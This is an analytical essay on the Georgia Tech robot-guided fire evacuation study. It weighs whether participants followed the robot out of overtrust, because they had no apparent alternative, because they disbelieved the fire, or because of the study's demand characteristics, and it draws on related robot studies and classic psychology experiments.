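The theoretical argument rests on Lee and See's 2004 work on trust in automation, which describes trust as involving a "risky choice". Weerawardhana and colleagues take this to mean that following a robot indicates trust only if people felt at risk and felt they had a choice. They argue that people in a fire in an unfamiliar building may have a choice without feeling that they have one. Wagner based his own definition of trust on Lee and See, so the objection applies under the Georgia Tech group's own definition. Weerawardhana and colleagues consider handing over ID the best test of trust among the three scenarios, because people see a risk in it and know they can refuse.

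But people can also feel they have no choice because they trust the robot too much. Someone who is sure that a robot knows the way will stop looking for other exits and may say afterward that there weren't any. The open-ended question is better than asking about trust directly, but it would not identify such a person. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that some participants made up a story about the robot's role to justify a decision they had already made.

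The larger limitation is that all the choices were hypothetical. People watched a video or answered questions online, with no smoke and no need to evacuate. Their answers also seem to depend heavily on how the researchers presented the request. For the cable request, between 66% and 88% of those who watched the videos said they would comply, depending on the robot, compared with 32% in the third pilot.

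The fire scenario also doesn't mention a known exit, such as the door the person came in by, so it is hardly surprising that people could not think of anywhere else to go. Participants at Georgia Tech had walked through such a door minutes earlier. The pilots show that people will give "no other option" as a reason when a scenario describes none. This makes it a credible reason for following the robot in the smoky hallway, but doesn't establish that it was the reason there.

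### A crowd running the other way

If people follow a robot mainly because they can't think of anything better, they should stop when another way out becomes obvious. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, where Wagner moved after Georgia Tech, tested this online with a crowd that ran away from the robot's exit.

Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, placed 480 people in a simulated office, 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot guided them to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure eight, which most people in pilot tests rated as bad guidance. Then an emergency began with a 40-second countdown, and the robot directed people to an exit on the right. In half the conditions, a crowd of animated figures ran to the left. The two exits were equally far away, and people could not see either from where they started.

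The robot either led people all the way to its exit or stayed in place and pointed them toward the next in a line of three robots.

| How the robot guided people | Earlier guidance | Followed it with no crowd | Followed it with a crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led them to the exit | Good | 75% | 45% |
| Led them to the exit | Poor | 60% | 12% |
| Stood and pointed | Good | 27% | 2% |
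| Stood and pointed | Poor | 19% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced following by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 points with one. People seem to have held the mistake against the robot much more when they had another direction to take, as we would expect from the worked example. This may explain why the circuitous walk made no visible difference at Georgia Tech, where no one was running toward the known exit.

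But the results without a crowd weaken this explanation. Those people had no rival direction in view either, yet 40% did not follow the leading robot after a mistake, and most did not follow the pointing robot even when it had guided them well. The Georgia Tech robot also stood and pointed, and all 26 people in the main study followed it. At least on a screen, people complied far less often than that even when they had no obvious alternative.

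A running crowd is also a stronger alternative to the robot than a remembered door, because it suggests that many other people know where to go, while the door only gives a person somewhere to try. Nayyar and Wagner did not run significance tests on the crowd's effect because its movement gave people information that the other participants lacked.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, then tested whether a message from the robot could persuade people to follow it again. All 240 participants saw the robot make mistakes and the crowd run the other way. In the earlier experiment, 12% had followed the robot when it gave no message. Now 22% followed it after a simple invitation, and about 25% did when it added "because I am a robot", though neither increase was statistically significant. When the robot called itself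 an emergency robot, 32% followed it. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% did, almost as many as followed the crowd.

The most effective message gave people a reason to prefer one exit to the other and did not address the robot's earlier mistakes. This suggests that many of them were comparing the exits. A much longer explanation worked no better than a short one and delayed people by about seven seconds.

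Wagner points out that, in the recorded movements, some people who ended up with the crowd appear to have set off toward the robot's exit first. They may have followed the robot by default until they noticed somewhere else to go. He adds that people's movements often conflict with their own accounts. In the message experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but a smaller share reached the robot's corridor, even with the most persuasive message. People's statements about whether they noticed an exit sign may be unreliable too.

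### The door participants had come in by

All 26 participants in the main study at Georgia Tech had used the known exit minutes earlier, so it would be surprising if they had all forgotten it. The 13 in the efficient condition had walked straight from that door to the meeting room, so they can't have ignored it because circling had confused them. However, they had been given no reason to doubt the robot.

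A later experiment in a real building suggests that people will follow a robot even when a familiar exit is available. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) analyzed the behavior of 14 people whom a robot had led to a cubicle to read an article. After four minutes, the experimenters set off smoke alarms without warning. There were two clearly signed exits, and participants had come in by one of them. The robot headed for the other, which was farther away and unfamiliar, and 12 of the 14 followed it. Nayyar and colleagues reported the same year that about 95% of people followed the robot in the wider series of physical tests, which had 112 participants.

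The researchers set off alarms but describe no smoke, so poor visibility and fear of a smoky hallway can't explain why the 12 followed the robot. This weakens the case that the Georgia Tech participants needed such reasons to ignore the known exit. The comparison is limited because this robot had not failed beforehand and led people instead of pointing. Being in a real building with a real robot seems to make people much more willing to follow it, whether or not they have another exit.

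Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, planned a physical version of the online experiment in which actors ignore the robot's directions. If far fewer people followed the robot, as happened online, that would be good evidence that people in a real building follow a robot partly because they see nobody doing anything else.

The three participants at Georgia Tech who left by the known exit show that people could find and reach it through the smoke. All three were in the follow-up conditions, so they had a strong reason to look for another way out. This suggests that at least some of the others could have found the exit if they had looked.

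But most of the six people the robot directed to the dark room did not go back the way they had come. Following the robot is strong evidence of overtrust if they knew about a usable exit, but it could have been desperation if they had lost track of the exit. The two people who waited beside the robot behaved much as people do when they don't know where else to go, though they may also have expected better directions.

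Participants may have failed to look for another way out because they trusted the robot or because its lights held their attention, and these are very different explanations. The researchers could have learned something about this by asking each person, just before the alarm, to point toward the door they had come in by. Anyone who pointed the right way and then followed the robot would not simply have forgotten that door. A comparison group that came out into the same smoke without a robot would have shown how many people avoid the known exit on their own.

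## Following because the fire did not seem real

A participant who remembered where the known exit was could still have followed the robot because they did not believe the fire was real. They had come to take part in a study, and a hallway full of smoke may have looked like the next part of it. Someone who thought this would see no risk in walking to the wrong end of the building. They could follow a robot they considered useless, so following it is weak evidence that they trusted it.

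By the researchers' own definition, trust requires a risk, so a participant who is certain that the smoke comes from a machine is not trusting the robot. Wagner and colleagues set a minimum size for that risk, since very small ones hardly affect decisions, and they call situations in which the person risks nothing "equal outcomes". This participant is in such a situation, because the back exit, the known exit and even a dark room full of furniture all lead to the same questionnaire and the same $10.

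A participant might also have thought the fire was real but assumed that the university would step in before a volunteer was harmed. There was no fire, so participants were safe in the hallway. Georgia Tech thanks its Fire Safety Office for supporting the research.

Whether participants believed the fire was real affects whether "overtrust" is the right word. Someone who dismisses smoke may seem to underestimate the harm a bad guide could do, but a participant who judged the smoke harmless had not underestimated that harm. Dismissing smoke in the same way on an ordinary day at work would be dangerous, but people may well behave differently there.

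### How real the emergency seemed

Wagner reports in his slides that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that their confusion scores changed noticeably. He gives no figures for either and does not say whether confusion rose or fell. Presumably he means that people became more confused once the smoke appeared.

Participants' comments are consistent with the realism scores. Wagner and colleagues report that several explained the risk away as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. This second group may have believed that something was burning but not felt threatened by it, as often happens when an alarm goes off at work.

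*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* says in its abstract only that the smoke and alarms added a sense of urgency. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, later described the smoke as an attempt to make the emergency convincing. They acknowledged that this is hard when people know they are in an experiment, and that data from an unconvincing emergency are of uncertain validity.

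They also wrote that fight-or-flight responses occur only when people believe they may be in danger. This is a problem for another of the group's suggestions, that adrenaline made participants focus on the most obvious route and ignore the rest. If participants felt safe, they were unlikely to have had a surge of adrenaline.

The confusion scores are the best sign that the smoke had some effect, because a person who was sure the fire was a hoax would have had less to be confused about. But the scores fit uncertainty about the fire at least as well as fear of it, since someone trying to work out whether smoke in the middle of a survey was part of the study would also have felt confused.

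Some commenters on Schneier's post thought it was easy to tell that the emergency was staged. One, called "no fun", found it too convenient that an "Emergency Guide Robot" first appeared just before an emergency. Roger, who had been through an evacuation exercise, wrote that the smoke in such exercises has almost no smell. He also noticed that the researchers' video showed no floor wardens or other evacuees. His point about smell is doubtful here, since some participants reported smelling smoke, but hearing an alarm and seeing nobody else in the hallway is a good reason to be suspicious.

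Neither Georgia Tech nor Wagner and colleagues describe anyone running or calling for help. This is weaker evidence that participants thought the fire was fake than it seems, because Nayyar and colleagues note that most people in real emergencies also walk calmly to an exit. They cite a model in which about 75% of people do nothing at first because of denial and sensory overload. Wagner adds that in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

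### What ratings after the event can establish

Participants who gave the emergency a low realism score may still have believed in the fire when they opened the meeting-room door. By the time they answered, they had come through the smoke unharmed and were filling out another questionnaire, so they had much better evidence that the researchers had staged it. People also tend to think, once they know about a trick, that they suspected it all along. The word "realistic" is also ambiguous, so a participant could have believed in the fire for half a minute and still have given the emergency a low score for its thin smoke and empty hallway.

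Participants also had reasons to distort their answers. Admitting that a smoke machine had fooled them would have been embarrassing, and saying they had never felt in danger gave them a good excuse for walking away from a marked exit. Others may have called the emergency realistic to be kind to the researchers.

Comparing people with different realism scores would avoid some of these problems. Wagner and colleagues report that participants followed the robot whether or not they had found the experiment realistic. If even a few of those who called it realistic believed in the fire, disbelief cannot explain everyone's behavior. But the comparison can't show much more, because everyone in the main study followed the robot. The most useful scores would be those of the five people in the follow-up conditions who did not follow it. If the three who left by the known exit had found the fire unusually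 convincing, that would be good evidence that others followed because they found it less convincing.

Participants may have doubted that the fire was real even though they said they trusted the robot. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% indicated that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think people were reasoning after the fact, inferring their trust from what they had just done.

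An earlier experiment by the group gives another reason for caution about participants' reports of trust. In it, 128 people read short stories and judged whether a character's choice showed trust. When a story met the researchers' definition of trust, 93% of responses matched the definition. When a story did not meet it, for instance because nothing was at stake, only 66% did. People evidently see trust in some situations that fall outside the definition, so a participant could sincerely report trusting the robot while thinking the smoke was fake.

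It would have been better to stop participants as they left the hallway and ask what they had thought was happening when they opened the door. Physical measurements taken during the emergency would also have helped, because they don't depend on memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* how virtual reality lets them record grip strength and pupil size while people go through a crisis. As far as the published accounts show, nobody took similar measurements in the smoky hallway.

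### Staged danger in earlier experiments

Psychologists knew long before 2016 that people will do dangerous-looking things in a laboratory because they assume somebody has made them safe. In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment*, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) tested whether hypnosis could make people harm themselves or others. They asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant. Five of six hypnotized participants did all three, as did all six who were pretending to be hypnotized. Many participants who were neither hypnotized nor pretending also complied. Participants later said they had been sure that responsible experimenters would not let anyone get hurt. Orne and Evans had in fact taken precautions, such as putting a sheet of glass between the participants and the snake.

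If people will reach into acid because they assume the danger isn't real, they would readily walk through some smoke on the same assumption. But in Orne and Evans's laboratory, an experimenter directly asked participants to perform each act.

Roboticists have tested whether a more alarming consent form makes people less likely to assume they are safe. In one study, 19 people received forms that described different levels of risk, along with a task that hid the purpose of the research. The researchers expected the forms to make people feel less safe. People did view some features of the robot differently depending on the risk described, but this finding concerns their opinion of the robot, not their willingness to follow it. The sample is also too small to settle much.

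Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s provide far more data on whether participants believed the situation was real. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. The rest were unsure or leaned toward disbelief.

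Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalyzed an unpublished study of these answers by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average than people who did not. Doubt may have made it easier to go along with a bad instruction, or people who had given severe shocks may have told themselves afterward that they had never believed in them. Realism scores from Georgia Tech would have the same ambiguity, and they would be hard to relate to behavior because almost everyone there followed the robot.

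But students do not always ignore smoke in an experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it within six minutes. When two of the researchers' assistants sat with a student and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it.

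The students who were alone are the better comparison for the Georgia Tech participants, who had nobody beside them acting as if the smoke were normal. Most of these students took the smoke seriously enough to tell someone about it, but that is a small step and doesn't show that they feared for their lives. Students today may also be more suspicious of psychologists than students were in 1968.

The students who did not report the smoke put it down to steam or the air conditioning, and two of them suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Because they did not believe there was a fire, they stayed and carried on with the questionnaire.

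### Why disbelief does not choose an exit

Those students point to the main weakness of disbelief as an explanation for following the robot. Someone who thinks there is no fire risks nothing by following a bad robot, but also risks nothing by leaving through the known exit, waiting in the meeting room or looking for an experimenter. Disbelief explains why participants were willing to follow the robot, but not why nearly all of them went in its direction.

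If participants had felt safe and had no other reason to prefer either exit, they should have split between the two. The chance of all 26 choosing the robot's direction at random is about 1 in 67 million, so something must have made that direction more attractive. Habit would have favored the other exit, since people in no hurry have good reason to leave by the door they know.

In the experiments of Orne and Evans and of Milgram, the experimenter told participants what to do, and disbelief only made the instructions easier to follow. The commenter "no fun" similarly combines two reasons when he says he would have suspected a setup and then followed the robot "to complete the scenario". The second reason explains most of why he would have followed it, but it concerns what a participant thinks the study requires, which is a separate explanation.

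People who did not believe the fire was real may have had other reasons to follow the robot. They may have wanted to get away from the artificial smoke, which is unpleasant even when harmless. They may have been curious about where the robot would send them, or have walked toward the brightest thing in the hallway without much thought. Some may even have considered the robot a reliable guide to the building, in which case they had confidence in it but not trust as Wagner defines it.

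The group's online simulations show that disbelief in the fire is not enough by itself to make people follow a robot. Every participant knew there was no fire, yet most people in the virtual office abandoned a robot that had guided them badly. The comparison isn't perfect because the instructions gave them a simulated life to save. Wagner also cites an experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot's guidance during a simulated evacuation. He does not describe what those people believed about the danger, but evidently a physical robot can fail to get most people to follow it in a staged evacuation.

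Nearly everyone followed the robot in Nayyar and colleagues' later experiment, which used smoke alarms. Some may have believed the emergency was real and others may not have. Either way, the robot's guidance seems to have overcome any preference for the familiar door.

Disbelief in the fire is a much stronger explanation when combined with another reason to follow the robot, such as wanting to finish the study properly. A participant with both would have followed the robot without trusting it at all, so how well it had navigated earlier would not have mattered. This accounts for the lack of any difference between the circuitous and efficient conditions.

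### Probably a drill, but perhaps not

Many participants may have been unsure whether the fire was real. Even to someone who thinks an alarm is probably a drill, a small chance of a real fire can matter if the possible harm is great.

An example with invented numbers shows how small that chance can be. Suppose that a participant has watched the robot get lost, and thinks that in a real fire its exit would be safe with a probability of 0.5 and the known exit with a probability of 0.7. They regard getting trapped as a loss of 100 points. They also have a mild reason to follow the robot that has nothing to do with safety, such as avoiding an awkward moment, and this is worth 2 points to them. If *q* is the probability they give to the fire being real, the expected cost of choosing the robot's exit over the known one is

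*q* × (0.7 − 0.5) × 100 = 20*q* points.

Participants should follow the robot only if 20*q* is less than 2, so *q*, the probability that the fire is real, must be below 0.1. A participant who is 95% sure of a drill follows the robot, because the expected loss from following is 1 point. One who is 80% sure leaves by the known exit, because the expected loss from following is 4 points. If getting trapped loses 1,000 points instead, even a 1% chance of a real fire outweighs the reason for following.

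If assuming that someone would come to the rescue reduces the loss to 5 points, the expected loss from following is at most 1 point, and the participant follows the robot even if they are certain that the fire is real. Asking only whether people believed the fire was real would therefore miss some of those who felt safe.

Doubt about the fire can only change the choice of people who would otherwise have left by the known exit. People who think the robot's exit is at least as safe would follow the robot in a drill or a real fire.

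| Belief about the danger | Effect of the robot's earlier failure | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| Certain there is none | None | Depends entirely on reasons other than safety, and may be to stay put |
| Almost certain there is none | Small, unless the imagined harm is very great | Mostly the same, with a few people using the known exit |
| Probably a drill, but perhaps not | Noticeable | People who have lost confidence in the robot tend to use the known exit |
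| Convinced of real danger | Largest | Whichever exit seems safer |

The main study fits the top row best, if participants had some other reason to follow the robot. It fits the lower rows only if all 13 people in the circuitous condition still thought the robot's exit was at least as safe as the door they had used, which would make trust part of the explanation again.

The follow-up conditions fit the top row less well. Someone certain there was no danger had little to fear from the dark room, yet compliance seems to have dropped most when the robot pointed there. Three people also left by the marked exit. This suggests that at least some participants cared where the robot was sending them, although even a person in a drill may see no point in climbing over furniture. But the two people who waited beside the robot for further instructions behaved more like people in an exercise than people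 who feared for their lives. So did the two who, according to Engadget, never left the room, although people also ignore real alarms.

Real people are unlikely to weigh small probabilities as carefully as in the example. Many treat "probably a drill" as "a drill", and those participants would have behaved like complete disbelievers. Others may have followed the robot as a precaution, because it would do no harm in a drill and might help in a fire. This second group would have relied on the robot to some extent, so participants who partly believed in the fire may still have trusted the robot, unlike complete disbelievers.

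Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by varying only how believable the danger is. If disbelief kept people in the circuitous condition following the robot, a more convincing fire should make some of them stop. If they followed because they trusted the robot under pressure, a more convincing fire should leave the number who follow unchanged or increase it.

Holbrook and colleagues have built a virtual-reality experiment that could test part of this. Participants first learn that they may use any exit. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors, a gunman attacks, and the robot then tries to lead the participant away from nearby exits and toward danger. In a comparison condition, the robot announces that it will power down, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice. The researchers say that participants take the crisis seriously and behave much as people did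 in earlier experiments in real buildings. But people may have felt safe in both settings, so this similarity does not show that those in the real buildings believed they were in danger.

The group is now adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to cause real pain when a participant is injured in the simulation. Participants would still know that the gunman was not real, but they could no longer assume that a wrong turn would have no consequences for them. If they still followed a robot that had already led them the wrong way, disbelief would be a much less plausible explanation.

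## Following because the study seemed to ask for it

People who felt safe in the smoke still needed a reason to follow the robot instead of going back to the door they knew, and being in a study may have given them one. They had agreed to take part in research that centered on a robot from the start, and that robot was now pointing down a hallway. Such cues, from which participants work out what the researchers expect them to do, are called demand characteristics. Someone who responded to them would have followed the robot because the study seemed to call for it, whatever they thought of the robot's navigation.

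### How far people will go for an experiment

The idea comes from Martin Orne's research on hypnosis, in which he found that experimenters had a great deal of control even over people who were not hypnotized. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), Orne describes an experimenter who asked casual acquaintances for a favor and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically asked where to do them.

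Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would give it up. They gave a participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and after five and a half hours gave up waiting for the participant to quit. In a more frustrating version, participants picked up a card after each sheet, and every card carried the same instruction to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept going for several hours, and said later that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

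Orne calls this work informal, and each group had only three or four people, so it can't show how common such persistence is. But walking to the back of a building is a much smaller thing to do for a study than destroying hours of one's own arithmetic.

Orne explained the persistence by what participants believe about research. College students in particular tend to think that science is worthwhile, and they want their own session to be useful. They often ask afterward, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Orne suggested that participants, largely without being aware of it, try to work out a study's real purpose and then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. A participant at Georgia Tech could therefore say sincerely that they had followed the robot because they trusted it, and still have been responding to what the study seemed to require.

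Orne also held that every experiment has demand characteristics and that researchers cannot remove them. The Georgia Tech experiment certainly had some, so the question is how far they explain why participants followed the robot.

### Helping, looking good and finishing the task

Participants might follow the robot to help the researchers, to make a good impression, or to finish what they had agreed to do. These motives don't lead to the same behavior, though they are easy to confuse.

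Participants who want to help have to guess what result the researchers hope for. The Georgia Tech engineers expected people to abandon a robot that had got lost. A participant in the circuitous condition who guessed this and wanted to support the hypothesis would have left by the known exit. All 13 followed the robot instead, so if they were trying to help, they had guessed wrong.

Participants could easily have guessed the hypothesis wrong and assumed that the engineers wanted people to follow the robot, since they had built it as a guide and asked people to follow it. Some participants may also have hoped the robot would do well because they were at an engineering university. But this explanation depends on nearly everyone making the same mistake about the hypothesis, including people who had just watched the robot drive in circles.

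Participants who wanted to look good could have chosen either exit. They might have followed the robot to appear cooperative, or used the door with the exit signs to appear sensible. Orne accepted that people care about their image, though he thought they care more about being useful. Since people differ in what they think makes a good impression, at least a few of the 26 people in the main study should have used the known exit if this were their only motive.

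Participants could have followed the robot simply to finish the task, without guessing the hypothesis. Staff had asked them to follow a robot, nobody had announced that the session was over, and the robot was giving directions again. Roger, a commenter on Schneier's post, noticed behavior in the researchers' video that fits this explanation. During the guidance phase, a young man followed the robot in tight circles. Roger doubted that the man thought this was the way to the conference room. Someone who only wanted to get there could have waited for the robot to stop circling, whereas someone who had agreed to follow it would circle too. The clip shows only one man, but his behavior is hard to explain by confidence in the robot's navigation.

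This explanation fits the Broken and Immobilized conditions less well. In those conditions, the breakdown had ended the instruction to follow the robot, yet most people followed it in the smoke anyway. They may have thought the task had restarted when the robot reappeared, but they were no longer just continuing what they had been doing.

### The cues in the building

The opening task was the clearest cue, because it taught participants before anything went wrong that the study involved following the robot. Staff had also said that participants would receive further instructions in the meeting room, although the stated purpose of the walk was only to get there, and participants could reasonably have concluded that they were done following once they arrived. When an alarm sounded and the robot stood outside with its arms pointing, they could naturally have taken this for the next instruction.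 Two people stayed beside the robot waiting to be told more, as if they saw it as a source of instructions.

Georgia Tech Research Institute describes the survey as being about robots, so participants could infer that the researchers were interested in the robot and in their reactions to it. They took the survey a few minutes after the robot had either done its job or failed at it. Orne noted that when researchers give a test twice with some treatment in between, even the dullest student realizes that they expect a change. Similarly, a participant who had just followed a lost robot and was now answering questions about robots might have suspected that the detour was deliberate. The obvious guess would then be that the study was about how people react to a robot's mistakes, which is as much a reason to stop following the robot as to continue. The cover story did not weaken this cue, because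 it included the survey.

The words "Emergency Guide Robot" contradicted the cover story, in which nobody had mentioned emergencies. Participants had walked behind that label before the alarm went off, so they could easily conclude that the researchers had built the robot for this moment and wanted to see it used. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, add that the sign lit up during the evacuation. Participants who said they followed the robot because of the sign explained that it made the robot seem more legitimate. They may have meant that the robot seemed a competent guide, or that it seemed the proper thing to follow.

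The timing of the emergency could also have made participants suspicious. It began when the participant was alone behind a closed door with a set task, and the robot was in position when the door opened. A participant could infer that the smoke was the real experiment and that the researchers were measuring which exit they chose. The cover story probably reduced this suspicion, since people who expect to read an article and go home have less reason to look for a trick. But Orne observed that students know psychologists often conceal a study's purpose, and so distrust even the honest ones. Participants who suspected a trick may also have doubted that the marked exit was safe. Mel, another of Schneier's readers, wondered what the researchers might have done to the exit signs.

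Participants in the breakdown conditions had also seen a member of staff come to deal with the problem when the robot stopped. When nobody came as the hallway filled with smoke, anyone who remembered the earlier intervention could have concluded that this time everything was going to plan.

Participants may have picked up some cues before they entered the building. Orne counted campus rumor among demand characteristics. Wagner warns that word of a fake emergency can spread quickly at a university, so he recommends completing such experiments within a few days and nights. A participant who had heard about the smoke from a friend would have known that there was no fire and that a robot would be pointing to an exit.

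It is hard to know whether participants still believed the cover story when they opened the door, because neither they nor the researchers had much reason to raise the subject. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide their suspicions so that their session will count, and experimenters don't press them because an admission would mean discarding the data. He proposed beginning with a very general question, such as what the participant thought the experiment was about, and insisting on a guess from anyone who said they didn't know. The published accounts of the Georgia Tech questionnaire mention questions about trust and realism, but no general question of this kind.

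### A faulty robot with odd requests

If people followed the robot because of the study's cues, their opinion of the robot should hardly matter. They should follow a robot that got lost about as readily as one that didn't.

The main study fits this prediction, but it also fits the other explanations. The results from the virtual office seem to contradict it, because most people there abandoned a robot that had guided them badly, although they too knew they were in a study about a robot. However, they had permission to take any path, which would remove much of the pressure to follow. The robot's mistake may also have made these online participants think the researchers wanted them to abandon it. But participants in the building saw almost the same events, so anyone making this second reply would have to explain why they drew the opposite conclusion.

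Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had people interact in a home setting with a companion robot that worked either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking people to throw away private letters and pour orange juice into a flower pot. The faults changed how participants saw the robot, but *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that they had "no impact on participants' willingness to comply with its instructions", and adds that people did most of what the robot asked.

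Participants noticed the faults, thought less of the robot because of them, and did what it asked anyway, which is close to what demand characteristics should produce. Overtrust explains this pattern less well, since people who rely on a robot because they overestimate it should rely on it less when their estimate falls. Participants are also unlikely to have believed that orange juice was good for the plant. They more likely assumed that a request made during an experiment had a point, much as Orne's participants did when they were asked to tear up their sums.

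Booth and colleagues report that participants in Salem's experiment were less likely to carry out requests whose effects they could not undo, and that none carried out a request that breached digital privacy. But Aroyo and colleagues say that people complied even when doing so leaked information. If Booth and colleagues are right, wanting to be a good participant did not override every other concern, and we might expect it to give way to fear of a real fire too.

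Salem and colleagues did not vary whether people knew they were in a study, so their results can't show that this knowledge caused people to comply. Participants may have been polite to the robot, or thought that a wasted glass of juice wasn't worth an argument. They may also have thought the requests came from the researchers, which is different from wanting the study to succeed. Following a bad guide through smoke also seems far riskier than ruining a houseplant, unless a person has already decided that the fire isn't real.

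### A robot at the dormitory door

If people follow robots because a study seems to ask for it, fewer should comply when they don't know they are being studied. Booth and colleagues come closest to these conditions. In March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot with a hidden operator outside or inside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passersby to let it through. The experimenters had no contact with participants beforehand, and participants learned about the study only in an interview afterward. The researchers excluded about ten people who had already heard of the study, and switched between dormitories to limit the effect of rumors.

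The experiment involved 108 people in 72 encounters. In some encounters, the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for a fictional company, Robot Grub.

| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter the building | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter with a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

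People who were alone let the robot in 19% of the time when it had no visible purpose, and many said they couldn't tell what it was for. When it appeared to be delivering cookies, they let it in 76% of the time. So people will do what a robot asks even when they have no study to cooperate with, provided the request makes sense to them. A robot labeled for emergencies that points the way during a fire alarm has at least as clear a purpose as one delivering cookies.

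Of the people who refused the robot at the dormitory, one backed away and went in by another door about 20 meters away, and another ran to fetch the security guard. Both were sensible responses to a request from a strange machine, but nobody in the main study at Georgia Tech is known to have done anything comparable. People at the dormitory had not agreed to take part in a study, so they could walk off without spoiling someone's research.

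In the dormitory, participants suspected a prank in eight encounters and helped the robot in only three of them. These participants are the closest match to a Georgia Tech participant who suspected that the fire was staged. Outside a study, most people with that suspicion did not play along. But eight encounters is a very small sample, and the suspicion made no statistically significant difference. Nearly all of those who suspected a bomb helped the robot, though they had a much better reason to refuse. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger.

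The Georgia Tech robot offered people help in an apparent emergency, while the Harvard robot asked for a favor that broke the dormitory's rules, so the drop from 26 of 26 in the smoke to 3 of 16 at the door can't be attributed to the absence of a study alone. The high figure for cookies shows that people don't comply with robots only to please researchers, but that motive may still have influenced people in Atlanta, who had signed up for a robot study, accepted $10 and spent the session following a robot. To measure what those cues contributed, researchers would have to stage the same encounter twice and tell only one group that it was part of a study.

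The later smoke-alarm experiment by Nayyar and colleagues does not rule out that people followed the robot because the study seemed to ask for it. Participants did not expect the alarm, but they knew they were in an experiment with a robot, so they may have been responding to some of the same cues as people at Georgia Tech.

### Asking people who never saw the smoke

Orne proposed a way to find out what a study's cues suggest without running the study. Researchers explain the procedure and show the materials to people from the same population as the real participants, then ask them what they think the hypothesis is and how they would behave. He later called such comparison groups quasi-controls, in a 1969 chapter listed in the University of Pennsylvania's *Martin Theodore Orne*. If these people describe the same behavior the real participants showed, the cues alone may have been enough to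 produce it.

At Georgia Tech, Orne's method would have meant showing some students the robot and the survey, describing the detour, the smoke and the pointing arms, and asking what they would do. If nearly all of them said they would follow the robot because that seemed to be the point of the study, the demand explanation would be much stronger. If most said they would go back to the door, it would be somewhat weaker but still possible, because people sitting in a quiet office may overestimate how well they would judge the situation in the hallway. Orne called the method an approximation, not a proof.

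The engineers do not appear to have run such a control. All 42 participants went through the emergency, and Georgia Tech mentions no other group.

The virtual office is the nearest substitute, and its results suggest that the scenario alone does not lead people to follow a robot that has guided them badly. But people there played through the scenario instead of saying what a participant in the building ought to do. Participants in Weerawardhana and colleagues' pilots did say what they would do, but nobody described a study to them. Two of Schneier's readers, "no fun" and Neto, agreed about following the robot to finish the exercise. Both had already read that everyone had followed it, so their predictions are weak evidence.

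Orne also tested whether a study's trappings could produce an effect on their own. In sensory deprivation experiments, people spend hours with little to see or hear and show various signs of mental disturbance. Researchers give them release forms, and a panic button in case they can't bear it. Orne kept the forms and the button but removed the deprivation. His participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten controls did the same without the button, and knew they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group differed from the controls in the direction that researchers would expect from real deprivation. Only six of those differences passed a lenient test of statistical significance, but the combined result was strong (*p* = 0.001).

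A similar test for the evacuation robot would use the same robot without an emergency. Participants would finish the survey, open the door onto a clear, quiet hallway, and find the robot lit up and pointing toward the back exit. If nearly everyone still followed it, the study's cues would be enough to explain the direction people took, without smoke or trust under pressure. If most people went back to the door they had come in by, the emergency must have contributed something beyond the cues.

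### Would an eager participant enter a dark room?

Compliance seems to have dropped most in the Incorrect Guidance condition, in which the robot pointed to a dark, partly obstructed room. This counts against the idea that people followed the robot to please the researchers, because they should then have followed it there too. However, only six people faced that choice.

However, the dark room may have changed what participants thought the researchers wanted. An exit at the back of the building is a believable place to send someone in a fire, so following seems to be the expected response. A dark room full of furniture is so plainly wrong that a participant might conclude the researchers were testing whether people notice a robot's mistakes. A participant who wanted to help the study would then refuse to follow. Orne's theory gives this some support, because he suspected that cues work best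 when they aren't too obvious. He wrote that once students are fully aware of what an experimenter expects, they tend to try so hard to be honest that they may do the opposite.

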